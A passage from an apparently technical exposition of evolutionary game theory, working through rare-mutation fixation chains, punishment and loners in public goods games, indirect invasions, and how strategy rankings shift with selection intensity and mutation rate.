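Weaker selection changes the shares but not the cycle. Hauert and colleagues used a Moran process with these payoffs, 100 individuals, groups of five and a moderate selection strength. The probability of leaving was about 0.07 for the loner state, 0.08 for the cooperator state and 0.25 for the defector state. Loners had a share of 48%, cooperators 39% and defectors 13%. Defectors were the rarest because loners replaced them quickly.

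The same cycle of wins and losses can lead to other shares. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions*, studied a public goods game with several rounds, in which "excluders" contribute, pay to monitor the group and expel defectors in a certain round. If they expel them early, defectors replace cooperators, excluders replace defectors, and cooperators replace excluders because they save the cost of monitoring. Every successful mutant has an advantage from the start, and under strong selection each strategy has a share of one third. Under weak selection excluders are the most common. If the expulsion comes too late, a single excluder can no longer spread among defectors. Under strong selection the population then defects all the time, so the combined share of the two contributing strategies falls from two thirds to zero.

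### Adding punishers

Punishers contribute to the pot as cooperators do, and then pay to impose a fine on every defector in their group. In the example of Hauert and colleagues, a fine of 1 costs the punisher 0.3. This creates a second dilemma, since cooperators who leave the punishing to others save the cost. Under strong imitation, the fourth strategy adds these possibilities:

- A punisher among loners is in the same position as a cooperator among loners, so $\rho_{L\to P} = 1/2$.
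- Punishers and cooperators earn the same when there are no defectors to fine. Each can replace the other only by neutral drift, so $\rho_{P\to C} = \rho_{C\to P} = 1/N$.
- Defectors and loners cannot spread among punishers. Defectors pay too many fines, and loners miss the returns from the pot.
- A single punisher among defectors bears the cost of fining them all and disappears.

The population can enter the defector state only from the cooperator state, and it can leave only for the loner state. Since the relevant probabilities are 1, $\lambda_D = \lambda_C$. It leaves the loner state with a total probability of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and enters it only from the defector state, so $\lambda_L = \lambda_D$. The balance for the punisher state is

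$$\frac{1}{N}\lambda_P = \frac{1}{2}\lambda_L + \frac{1}{N}\lambda_C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda_P = \left(\frac{N}{2}+1\right)\lambda_C.$$

Because the four shares add up to 1,

$$\lambda_P = \frac{N+2}{N+8}, \qquad \lambda_C = \lambda_D = \lambda_L = \frac{2}{N+8}.$$

A population of 92 consists of punishers 94% of the time and of each other strategy 2% of the time. The share of punishers is 67% in a population of 10 and 99.4% in a population of 1,000. This share rises with population size $N$ because cooperators, the only mutants that can replace punishers, need about $N$ attempts to do so, while the other strategies are replaced after one or two attempts.

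The population consists of loners only 2% of the time, but it always passes through this state when it recovers from defection. Once defectors have taken over, loners replace them, and the next successful mutant is as likely to be a punisher as a cooperator. If it is a cooperator, defectors nearly always take over again and loners replace them again, so the population reaches the loner state about twice, on average, before punishers return.

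### The same game without loners

Now suppose everyone has to take part. Only cooperators, defectors and punishers remain, and the fixation probabilities between them are the same as before. Cooperators can still replace punishers by drift. Once they have, a single defector takes over with probability 1 and a single punisher with probability $1/N$, so in a population of 92 the next state is 92 times as likely to be defection as punishment. Neither cooperators nor punishers can spread among defectors, so defection is permanent and its long-run share is 100%.

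This table compares the games. The moderate-selection results are those of Hauert and colleagues for a population of 100.

| Strategies in the game | Selection | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, L | strong | 25% | 25% | 50% | – |
| C, D, L | moderate | 39% | 13% | 48% | – |
| C, D, L, P (N = 92 if strong) | strong | 2% | 2% | 2% | 94% |
| C, D, L, P | moderate | 14% | 5% | 9% | 72% |
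| C, D, P | strong | 0% | 100% | – | 0% |
| C, D, P | moderate | 0% | 100% | – | 0% |

Loners are present only 2% of the time in the four-strategy model, but removing them would make punishers fall from 94% to 0%. This happens even though the contest between punishers and defectors is the same with or without loners.

A change that helps punishers in one contest can also make them less common overall. Hauert and colleagues considered punishers who fine loners as well as defectors. This makes the punisher state more secure once it is established, but a single punisher among loners now has to pay for fining them, and its probability of taking over falls from 0.07 to 0.005. The share of punishers drops from 72% to 40%. (Fining cooperators who do not punish hardly matters when mutations are rare, because it requires three strategies in one group.)

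Hauert and colleagues conclude that punishment is more likely to establish cooperation in joint projects that people can stay out of, such as a collective hunt, than in those they cannot avoid, such as preserving the climate. The experimental evidence they cite is suggestive but indirect. Players who could choose between a public goods game with punishment and one without it came to prefer the game with punishment, in most cases after some rounds of hesitation. However, these players did not have the option of staying out of both games.

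### Indirect invasion

In the compulsory game, defectors cannot invade a population of punishers directly, but they still replace it through an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant spreads by drift and allows another mutant to invade. Here the neutral mutants are cooperators, who earn as much as punishers when there are no defectors. Once cooperators have taken over, defectors can invade.

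A population of punishers can be far more likely to reach defection through cooperation than directly. For a population of 100 with the payoffs above and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for fixation probabilities gives a single defector a chance of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ of taking over from punishers. A single cooperator takes over with probability 0.01, and the population then moves to defection about four times out of five. The route through cooperation is therefore about 60,000 times as likely as the direct one.

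Evolutionary game theorists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if every rare mutant does worse than the residents, and neutrally stable if some mutants do equally well but none does better. Van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, points out that neutrally stable strategies can differ greatly in stability, depending on whether the neutral mutants they admit give other mutants an advantage. His criterion of robustness against indirect invasions distinguishes the two cases. Punishment in the compulsory game fails this test, although no mutant has a direct advantage over it.

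The same problem arises in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When everyone plays tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, a player who always cooperates behaves just like everyone else and can spread by drift. Players who always defect can then exploit the unconditional cooperators. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) shows that if the game is likely enough to continue for another round, no strategy is robust against such indirect invasions, and that they can lead to more cooperation as well as less.

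Mutants may not be exactly neutral, since a more complicated strategy probably costs something to use. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) added small costs of complexity, which make "always defect" the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Indirect invasions remained important, now through "almost neutral" mutants, and some of them led out of full defection. A small cost makes little difference because the population is finite. With $N = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a mutant that always earns 0.01 less than the residents takes over with probability 0.0095, compared with 0.0100 for a neutral one.

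### When the contests do add up

There are games in which one can combine pairwise results directly. Let $S_{XY}$ be the sum of the payoff differences between strategies X and Y over all mixed states of a population that contains only these two. Under the Fermi rule, the ratio $\rho_{Y\to X}/\rho_{X\to Y}$ is $e^{\beta S_{XY}}$. Now suppose that the sums cancel around every loop of three strategies:

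$$S_{XY} + S_{YZ} + S_{ZX} = 0.$$

One can then give each strategy a single score $s_X$ such that $S_{XY} = s_X - s_Y$. If every share $\lambda_X$ is proportional to $e^{\beta s_X}$, jumps from X to Y are as frequent as jumps from Y to X for every pair, so the balance equations hold. The ratio of two strategies' shares is therefore the same whether or not a third strategy is present.

A public goods game with different levels of contribution meets this condition. In the linear example of the previous section, the sum for full contributors against defectors is −42. For players who contribute half, it is −21 against defectors and +21 against full contributors, so the sums around the loop add to zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shares of defectors, half-contributors and full contributors are about 88%, 11% and 1%.

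The compulsory game with punishers violates the condition because the sums around the loop add up to 140 instead of 0. The sum is +98 for punishers against defectors, because punishers' fines outweigh their costs once punishers are common. It is +42 for defectors against cooperators and 0 for cooperators against punishers. The table below gives the shares from the three-strategy chain for this game, and its last column shows what a contest between punishers and defectors alone would suggest.

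| Selection intensity β | Cooperators | Defectors | Punishers | Punishers, if only defectors oppose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 29% | 29% | 42% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 42% | 42% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 72% | 23% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | practically 100% |

As selection becomes stronger, punishers dominate the direct contest with defectors more completely, but their share in the full game eventually falls to zero. To replace defectors, punishers must spread from a single mutant through a long stretch in which they do worse than the defectors, and strong selection makes this nearly impossible. Cooperators, however, can replace punishers by neutral drift, which stronger selection doesn't prevent.

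Under very weak selection, however, simple addition is a good approximation. With $n$ strategies,

$$\lambda_X \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{\beta}{n^2}\sum_{Y \neq X} S_{XY}.$$

The totals are +98 for punishers, −42 for cooperators and 42 − 98 = −56 for defectors. At $\beta = 0.01$, these totals predict shares of 44%, 29% and 27%, close to those in the table. At $\beta = 0.1$, they predict that the population consists entirely of punishers 142% of the time, which is impossible.

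### Rankings that change with selection intensity

This game is the opening example in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013). Many results about cooperation assume weak selection because it simplifies the formulas. Wu and colleagues asked whether the ranking of strategies stays the same when selection is stronger. In the game with punishers, the ranking changes twice. Defectors overtake cooperators between $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.02, and they overtake punishers at about 0.05. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal whether fitness rises exponentially or linearly with payoff.

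With two strategies and the Fermi rule, the ranking is the same for every $\beta$, because the sign of $S_{XY}$ does not depend on $\beta$. Wu and colleagues show that this result partly depends on the imitation rule. In a three-player game, the ranking of two strategies can change with $\beta$ if learners respond to payoff differences according to another S-shaped curve, based on the error function from statistics. In two-player games with two strategies, the ranking stays the same under any imitation rule of this kind.

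With three strategies, two of them can swap ranks as selection intensity changes, even in a two-player game. Wu and colleagues prove that for any smooth, strictly increasing imitation function, any selection intensity and a sufficiently large population, there is such a game in which the swap happens at that intensity. In the game they construct, all three strategies are equally common both without selection and in the limit of infinitely strong selection, so a researcher who checked only these extremes would miss the swap.

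To find out how common such reversals are, Wu and colleagues generated random two-player games, drawing each entry of the payoff matrix independently from either a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 or a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They computed the abundances from the embedded chain, raising the selection intensity from zero to the highest value the computer could handle, and counted how often two strategies swapped ranks. The choice of distribution made little difference.

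| Number of strategies | Probability of at least one rank change |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | more than one quarter |
| 4 | more than one half |
| 8 or more | almost 1 |

With five strategies, the expected number of changes is already above one. These figures count any swap, including one between the two least common strategies, so the most common strategy changes less often than this. Payoffs in a model of cooperation also follow from a few parameters, such as $r$ and $c$, rather than being random. A particular model may therefore have a stable ranking even with many strategies, but the simulations show that one cannot assume this.

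Wang and Durrett (2018), in a paper also called *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, put the frequency of rank changes in those random games at about 45%. They also derived formulas that help to explain the changes. Let the population grow while the product $\kappa = \beta N$ stays fixed, and let $a_{ij}$ be the payoff of strategy $i$ against strategy $j$. Subtracting a constant from each column of the payoff matrix doesn't affect payoff differences, so one can set the payoff of each strategy against itself to zero. Under the Fermi rule, the probability that a $j$ mutant takes over a population of $i$ players is then approximately

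$$\rho_{i\to j} \approx \frac{1}{N I_{ij}}, \qquad I_{ij} = \int_0^1 \exp\left(-\kappa\left[a_{ji}x - (a_{ij}+a_{ji})\frac{x^2}{2}\right]\right)dx.$$

The expression in square brackets is the payoff advantage that the mutants have accumulated by the time their share reaches $x$. The integral replaces the sum in the exact formula for fixation probabilities. The integral usually has no simple solution, but it becomes simple when $\kappa$ is very small or very large.

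If $\kappa$ is small, strategies rank by the total of $a_{ij} - a_{ji}$ over all opponents $j$, so the pairwise results add up. If $\kappa$ is large and three strategies beat one another in a cycle, a strategy's share is inversely proportional to the advantage that the first mutants of its conqueror have over it. Wang and Durrett give this example, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X:

| Payoff of | against X | against Y | against Z |
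|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Y | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 4 | −1 | 0 |

The totals are −2 for X, −1 for Y and +3 for Z, so under weak selection Z is the most common and X the least. Under stronger selection, Z replaces X, with its first mutants earning 4 more than the residents. X replaces Y with an advantage of 1, and Y replaces Z with an advantage of 2. Each strategy's share is inversely proportional to the advantage of the mutants that replace it, so the shares of X, Y and Z are 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, making Y the most common. Z's large margin over X raises Z's total, but under stronger selection that margin mainly shortens the time spent in the X state.

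The ranking changes when $\kappa$ is about 2, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.02$ in a population of 100, so the order can change without strong selection. In another of Wang and Durrett's examples, the least common strategy for small $\kappa$ is the most common for large $\kappa$, while in a third the ranking never changes. They could not identify the class of games with a constant ranking, and suspect there may be no simple answer.

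Group games in structured populations show similar reversals. In *Evolution of cooperation in multilevel public goods games with community structures*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2011) modelled a population divided into communities, with one public goods game inside each community and another between them. Individuals usually imitate members of their own community and occasionally outsiders, and the strength of imitation can differ between the two. If communities are large and numerous enough, punishers replace defectors more easily than defectors replace punishers, however strong imitation is. Yet if both kinds of imitation are strong, defectors are more common than either cooperators or punishers. If imitation inside communities is weak, or imitation between them is strong enough to outweigh it, cooperators and punishers are both more common than defectors. The difference comes from the contest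 between cooperators and defectors, in which punishers do not take part.

### What the full chain gets right

A defender of the rare-mutation method can reply that it handles all these cases correctly. The embedded chain produced the 94% for punishers and the 100% for defectors, and Wu and colleagues used it to detect the changes in ranking. Its balance equations account for every route between states, including indirect invasions. The mistakes arise when people leave out these equations, drop a strategy because it is rare, or rely on a single selection intensity.

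The reply is correct within its limits, and the calculation is easy to repeat for many values of $\beta$. Hauert and colleagues also varied the loners' income and the multiplier, and punishers remained dominant.

However, the chain can only be right about the strategies it includes. The result that compulsory games end in defection is correct for cooperators, defectors and punishers, and someone who had not thought of loners would have no reason to doubt it. This limitation is most serious when the number of possible strategies is unlimited, as in repeated games. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* draws on results from evolutionary game theory which imply that every Nash equilibrium of that game, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, can be destabilised by some sequence of mutants. Without a finite list of strategies, populations keep moving between equilibria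 with different levels of cooperation. Any matrix a researcher writes down for such a game leaves out some of the possible steps.

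## Which payoffs does a two-strategy analysis never see?

Even with a complete list of strategies, the embedded chain can leave out mixed-group payoffs, which are the payoffs players earn in groups with at least three different strategies. In the game with loners, for example, a cooperator whose co-players are two cooperators, one defector and one loner earns 1.25. The chain follows only contests between cooperators and defectors, defectors and loners, and loners and cooperators, so it never includes such a group. Changing this payoff to 0 or 100 would not change any fixation probability or the long-run shares.

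### Counting the payoffs

With $n$ strategies and groups of size $d$, each strategy has one payoff for every possible combination of co-players, which makes $n\binom{d+n-2}{d-1}$ payoffs in all. A contest between strategies $i$ and $j$ involves only groups whose members all use $i$ or $j$. For strategy $i$, these are the group in which everyone uses $i$, which is the same in every contest, and the groups in which between 1 and $d-1$ co-players use the rival strategy. With $n-1$ possible rivals, the two-strategy contests therefore use

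$$n\,[1 + (n-1)(d-1)]$$

payoffs. For $d = 2$ both expressions equal $n^2$, so every payoff of a two-player game appears in some contest. In larger groups this is true only if there are just two strategies.

| Group size | Strategies | Payoffs in all | Payoffs in two-strategy contests | Mixed-group payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 15 | 3 |
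| 5 | 3 | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| 5 | 4 | 140 | 52 | 88 |
| 9 | 16 | 7,845,024 | 1,936 | 7,843,088 |

The last row has the dimensions of the signalling game to which Pacheco and colleagues applied the rare-mutation method. The number of payoffs in two-strategy contests grows in proportion to the group size, while the total number grows roughly as the group size to the power $n-1$, so the mixed-group payoffs soon outnumber the two-strategy ones.

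### Two-player games at any mutation rate

In a two-player game, the payoffs from all the two-strategy contests together make up the complete game. They are enough to calculate the abundances even if mutations are frequent, but the calculation has to combine them differently. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, worked out how to do this for weak selection. Let $\nu = Nu$ be the scaled mutation rate, which is the average number of mutations in $N$ updates, and let $a_{ij}$ be the payoff of strategy $i$ against strategy $j$. In a large population, the abundance of strategy $k$ is

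$$\langle x_k\rangle = \frac{1}{n}\left[1 + \beta N(1-u)\,\frac{L_k + \nu H_k}{(1+\nu)(2+\nu)}\right],$$

where

$$L_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big[(a_{kk} - a_{jk}) + (a_{kj} - a_{jj})\big], \qquad H_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j a_{kj} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}.$$

If mutations are rare, $\nu$ is close to zero and only $L_k$ matters. It adds up the payoff differences from the contests between $k$ and each of its rivals, as the weak-selection approximation in the previous section did. If mutations are frequent, each strategy's share stays close to $1/n$ and the outcome depends on $H_k$, the difference between the payoff of strategy $k$ in an evenly mixed population and the population average. The formula holds for the Moran process and the Fermi rule, and for the Wright–Fisher process if $2Nu$ replaces $Nu$.

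Antal and colleagues illustrate the formula with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperators earn 10 from each other and 1 from defectors, while defectors earn 11 from cooperators and 2 from each other. They then add loners, who earn nothing and give others nothing.

| | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 8/3 | 4/3 | −4 |
| $H$ | 1 | 5/3 | −8/3 |

Without loners, defectors are more common than cooperators at every mutation rate. With loners, cooperators are the most common as long as $\nu$ is below 2, because they beat loners by a larger margin than defectors do. Above 2, defectors are the most common. In another game, raising the mutation rate produces six different orderings of the three strategies' shares and the neutral share of one third. Simulations with 30 individuals and a selection intensity of 0.003 agreed closely with the formula.

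These reversals involve no new payoffs. The same nine numbers enter $L$ and $H$ with different weights.

### The formula for three players

Gokhale and Traulsen extended this calculation to groups in *Strategy abundance in evolutionary many-player games with multiple strategies* (2011). For three players, the calculation has three steps.

1. Mutation pulls every strategy towards a share of $1/n$, and in the long run this pull must balance the effect of selection. The abundance is therefore $1/n$ plus $N(1-u)/u$ times the average change that selection causes in one update.
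2. Under weak selection, one can calculate this average change as if the population were neutral. If $a_{khi}$ is the payoff of strategy $k$ with co-players $h$ and $i$, it equals
$$\frac{\beta}{N}\left(\sum_{h,i} a_{khi}\,\langle x_kx_hx_i\rangle - \sum_{h,i,j} a_{hij}\,\langle x_kx_hx_ix_j\rangle\right).$$
The angle brackets denote the probability that individuals drawn at random have the strategies listed. The first sum contains strategy $k$'s own payoffs, and the second contains the payoffs of the whole population.
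3. These probabilities come from tracing the individuals back to their common ancestors, a technique from population genetics called coalescence theory. For example, no mutation has occurred since the last common ancestor of two random individuals with probability $1/(1+\nu)$, and then they share a strategy. Otherwise they share one with probability $1/n$.

The result is

$$\langle x_k\rangle = \frac{1}{n}\left[1 + \beta N(1-u)\,\frac{L_k + M_k\nu + H_k\nu^2}{(1+\nu)(2+\nu)(3+\nu)}\right].$$

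It requires a large population and a selection intensity much smaller than $1/N$.

The coefficients sort the payoffs by the number of strategies involved. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the sums of strategy $k$'s own payoffs in groups with one, two and three different strategies, where a pair of different co-players counts twice because it can occur in two orders. The population's payoffs involve samples of four, namely one $k$-player and a group of three. Let $q_1$ be the sum of the payoffs $a_{hij}$ for samples in which all four use the same strategy, $q_2$ for three of one kind and one of another, $q_3$ for two pairs, $q_4$ for one pair and two others that differ from it and from each other, and $q_5$ for four different strategies. Then

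$$L_k = \frac{1}{n}\left[2(n-1)p_1 + 3p_2 - 2q_2 - q_3\right],$$

$$M_k = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[3(n-1)p_1 + (n+3)p_2 + 3p_3 - 3q_2 - 2q_3 - q_4\right],$$

$$H_k = \frac{1}{n^3}\left[n(p_1+p_2+p_3) - (q_1+q_2+q_3+q_4+q_5)\right].$$

$L_k$ contains only payoffs from groups with one or two strategies. It can be rearranged as $2/n$ times the sum of the payoff differences between $k$ and each of its rivals, with all group compositions weighted equally. The second section showed that this criterion determines which of two strategies replaces the other more easily. Payoffs from groups with more than two strategies first appear in $M_k$, through $p_3$ and $q_4$. $H_k$ contains all the payoffs and again compares strategy $k$ with the average in an evenly mixed population.

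How often three random individuals use one, two or three strategies explains why mixed-group payoffs drop out when mutations are rare. These are the probabilities in a game with three strategies and no selection:

| Scaled mutation rate $\nu$ | One strategy | Two strategies | Three strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 91.0% | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 51.9% | 44.4% | 3.7% |
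| 10 | 17.5% | 65.7% | 16.8% |
| very large | 11.1% | 66.7% | 22.2% |

For small $\nu$, the share of groups with two strategies is proportional to $\nu$, and the share with three is proportional to $\nu^2$. Selection has to overcome the effect of mutation, which is also proportional to $\nu$. As $\nu$ shrinks, the effect of two-strategy groups on the abundances therefore approaches a constant, while the effect of three-strategy groups vanishes.

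For larger groups, the formula has $d - 2$ intermediate terms like $M_k$. Gokhale and Traulsen describe the calculation as possible but tedious, since the probabilities for each sample size depend on those for smaller samples. By the same reasoning as above, groups with $m$ different strategies first affect the abundances in proportion to $\nu^{m-2}$. A five-player game with four strategies has 88 mixed-group payoffs, of which 72 come from groups with exactly three strategies and 16 from groups with all four. The 72 start to affect the abundances at lower mutation rates than the 16.

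### A game in which one mixed-group payoff decides the ranking

Gokhale and Traulsen apply the formula to a three-player game with strategies A, B and C. Each row gives the strategies of the two co-players.

| Co-players | A earns | B earns | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B and B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C and C | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| A and C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 3 | 0 | 1 |

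A two-strategy analysis never uses the three payoffs from groups containing A, B and C together, which are 3 for A, 2 for B and 12 for C. The two-strategy contests use the other fifteen payoffs. For example, when A meets B, A's payoffs with co-players AA, AB and BB add up to 5, and B's add up to 6.

| Contest | Sum for the first | Sum for the second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5 | 6 | −1 |
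| A against C | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| B against C | 5 | 4 | +1 |

B beats both A and C, and A beats C. There is no cycle, so ranking them by number of wins also gives the order B, A, C. The differences sum to +1 for A, +2 for B and −3 for C, and multiplying these sums by 2/3 gives $L$.

For C, the payoff sums are $p_1 = 3$, $p_2 = 8$ and $p_3 = 24$, because the 12 counts twice. The sums for the population are $q_1 = 3$, $q_2 = 17$, $q_3 = 8$ and $q_4 = 43$. With only three strategies, $q_5 = 0$. Hence

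$$L_C = \frac{12 + 24 - 34 - 8}{3} = -2, \qquad M_C = \frac{18+48+72-51-16-43}{9} = \frac{28}{9}, \qquad H_C = \frac{3\cdot 35 - 71}{27} = \frac{34}{27}.$$

The table below lists the coefficients for all three strategies. The last two columns show what the coefficients would be if C earned 0 instead of 12 in a group with one A and one B.

| | $L$ | $M$ | $H$ | $M$ if 12 becomes 0 | $H$ if 12 becomes 0 |
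|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 0 | −2/27 | 8/3 | 22/27 |
| B | 4/3 | −28/9 | −32/27 | −4/9 | −8/27 |
| C | −2 | 28/9 | 34/27 | −20/9 | −14/27 |

Two strategies are equally common when their values of $L + M\nu + H\nu^2$ are equal. For A and B, this condition reduces to $5\nu^2 + 14\nu - 3 = 0$, so A overtakes B at $\nu = 0.2$. C overtakes B at $\nu = 5/11$ (about 0.45) and A at $\nu = 2/3$.

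| Scaled mutation rate $\nu$ | Mutation rate $u$ if $N = 30$ | Ranking | Ranking if 12 becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | below 0.7% | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| 0.2 to 0.45 | 0.7% to 1.5% | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.45 to 0.67 | 1.5% to 2.2% | A, C, B | A, B, C |
| above 0.67 | above 2.2% | C, A, B | A, B, C |

In the population of 30, C moves from last place to first when there is more than about one mutation in 45 updates. If C instead earns 0 in a group with an A and a B, it is last at every mutation rate. The two games have identical two-strategy contests, so the embedded chain gives the same shares for both at any selection intensity. In a large population with a high mutation rate, C comes first whenever it earns more than 6 in a group with an A and a B.

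Gokhale and Traulsen checked the formula by simulating a population of 30 with a selection intensity of 0.003. For each mutation rate, they averaged over 20,000 independent runs of two million updates each. The results agreed well with the formula, although it assumes a large population. The differences in abundance are small because selection is weak. When mutations are very rare, the formula gives 34.0% for B, 33.7% for A and 32.3% for C. At $u = 0.1$, it gives 33.8% for C, 33.3% for A and 32.9% for B.

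The formula also shows that a mixed-group payoff matters most at intermediate mutation rates. With three players and three strategies in a large population, its effect on the abundances is proportional to $\nu/[(1+\nu)(2+\nu)]$. This expression is zero at $\nu = 0$ and peaks at about $\nu = 1.4$. It then declines because very frequent mutation makes all strategies equally common whatever the payoffs.

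### Changes in ranking that need no mixed groups

A overtakes B at $\nu = 0.2$ in both versions of this game. If A and B also earned nothing in mixed groups, A would still overtake B, at $\nu = 0.25$. This happens mainly because the mutation rate changes the weights of the fifteen payoffs that do appear in the two-strategy contests.

Even with only two strategies, the ranking can depend on the mutation rate. Suppose that in groups of three, A earns 1 less than B if both co-players use the same strategy and 1.5 more if they use different ones. If mutations are rare, the three possible cases (two B-players, one of each, two A-players) have equal weights, and the differences add up to −1 + 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so B is more common. If mutations are frequent, each strategy stays close to half the population, and a player is twice as likely to meet one co-player of each kind as two A-players. The weighted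 sum is −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, so A is more common. The ranking changes at $\nu = 2$. Antal and colleagues show that in two-player games with two strategies, the condition for one strategy to be more common does not depend on the mutation rate.

In *Average abundancy of cooperation in multi-player games with random payoffs*, Kroumi and Lessard (2022) derive the abundance of cooperators and defectors for groups of any size, including when payoffs fluctuate over time. They find that a higher mutation rate can make it either easier or harder for weak selection to favour cooperation.

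We can predict this kind of change from the payoffs in the two-strategy contests alone, with a formula that allows for mutation. But we can't predict C's rise in the game above that way, because it depends on a payoff that doesn't occur in any of those contests.

### Freeloaders who need two kinds of producers

Gokhale and Traulsen's second example is a social dilemma among bacteria. The bacteria can use a resource worth $b$ only if their group produces two enzymes. Strain T1 makes the first enzyme at a cost $c_1$, and strain T2 makes the second at a cost $c_2$. If several members of a group belong to the same strain, they share its cost. Freeloaders, F, produce nothing. With $b = 1$, $c_1 = 0.6$ and $c_2 = 0.2$, the payoffs in groups of three are:

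| Payoff of | T1, T1 | T1, T2 | T1, F | T2, T2 | T2, F | F, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| T2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.07 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A freeloader benefits only if one co-player makes the first enzyme and the other makes the second, which requires all three strains in the group. In two-strategy contests freeloaders therefore always earn 0. They still win, because a producer without the other producer strain spends resources on an enzyme that is useless on its own. The rare-mutation method therefore correctly finds that freeloaders are the most common strain, with $L$ equal to 0.98 for F, 0.24 for T2 and −1.22 for T1, but it does so without using the one payoff that freeloaders get from living off other strains.

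As mutations become more frequent, T2 gains on the freeloaders and overtakes them at $\nu = 1.27$. If a freeloader earned nothing in the mixed group, this threshold would fall to $\nu = 0.59$, even though every two-strategy contest would be the same.

Gokhale and Traulsen compare this game with a two-player version, in which a freeloader always earns 0 because a single partner can never supply both enzymes. They state that freeloaders are the most common strain in this version at every mutation rate. But with the payoffs they list, the formula of Antal and colleagues puts T2 ahead once $\nu$ exceeds 1.8, a mutation rate of 6% in their population of 30. T2 therefore leads in both versions at high enough mutation rates, and the third player changes the rate at which it takes the lead.

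### Punishing those who do not punish

As the previous section showed, cooperators who leave the punishing to others can replace punishers by drift and open the way for defectors. An obvious remedy is second-order punishment, in which punishers also fine cooperators who do not punish. These fines require a cooperator, a punisher and a defector in the same group, because without a defector there is nobody to punish and cooperators behave just like punishers. The simulation software documented in Hauert's *Class CDLP* has the same condition built in.

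Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, include it in their payoffs. In the notation used here, with $W$ punishers, $Y$ defectors and a fine $\varphi$, a cooperator pays on average

$$\frac{(d-1)W}{N-1}\,\varphi\left[1 - \binom{N-Y-2}{d-2}\bigg/\binom{N-2}{d-2}\right].$$

The bracketed term is the probability that a group containing the cooperator and a given punisher also contains at least one defector. In a population of 100 with groups of five, this probability is 28% with ten defectors, 3% with one and zero with none.

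Second-order punishment can change payoffs a great deal where it applies. In the compulsory public goods game from the earlier examples, suppose a fine of 1 costs the punisher 0.3, and a group has two punishers, two cooperators and one defector. Without second-order punishment, each cooperator earns 1.4, each punisher 1.1 and the defector 0.4. With it, each cooperator pays two fines and earns −0.6, each punisher earns 0.5, and the defector still earns 0.4. If a third cooperator replaces the defector, everyone earns 2 with or without second-order punishment.

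The embedded chain is the same with and without second-order punishment, as Sigmund and colleagues point out, because the population never contains more than two strategies during a takeover. For frequent mutation and weak selection, however, the average payoffs in an evenly mixed population determine the ranking. Here they are, for a large population of cooperators, defectors and punishers in the compulsory game:

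| | Cooperators | Punishers | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without second-order punishment | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| With second-order punishment | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

With second-order punishment, punishers rank first and cooperators fall from first to last, narrowly behind defectors. Under the rare-mutation method, the rule would appear to have no effect.

*Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) concludes that second-order punishment cannot stop cooperators from replacing punishers by drift once the defectors are gone. This is correct if mutations are rare.

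Sigmund and colleagues also studied a kind of punishment for which the chain does include the second-order fine. "Pool-punishers" pay into a fund for sanctions before the public goods game begins, whereas the "peer-punishers" discussed so far impose fines themselves afterwards. Anyone who hasn't paid into the fund can be identified even if everyone contributes to the public good. Pool-punishers can therefore fine cooperators in a group that contains only these two strategies, and the fine affects the fixation probabilities. The table shows the long-run shares of punishers in a population of 92 under strong imitation, when players can also cooperate, defect or abstain.

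| Punishers in the game | Without second-order punishment | With second-order punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-punishers only | 94% | 94% |
| Pool-punishers only | 14% | 100% |
| Both | 94% peer, 0.3% pool | 100% pool |

The 14% arises because cooperators save the payment into the fund, so they always replace pool-punishers unless the cooperators are fined. Pool-punishers also fine peer-punishers for not paying into the fund when the two types compete. Sigmund and colleagues assume that peer-punishers do not fine pool-punishers in return, but add that this makes no difference to their result. When only these two types are present, nobody defects, so pool-punishers never reveal that they would not punish a defector themselves.

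### Games in which nothing is missing

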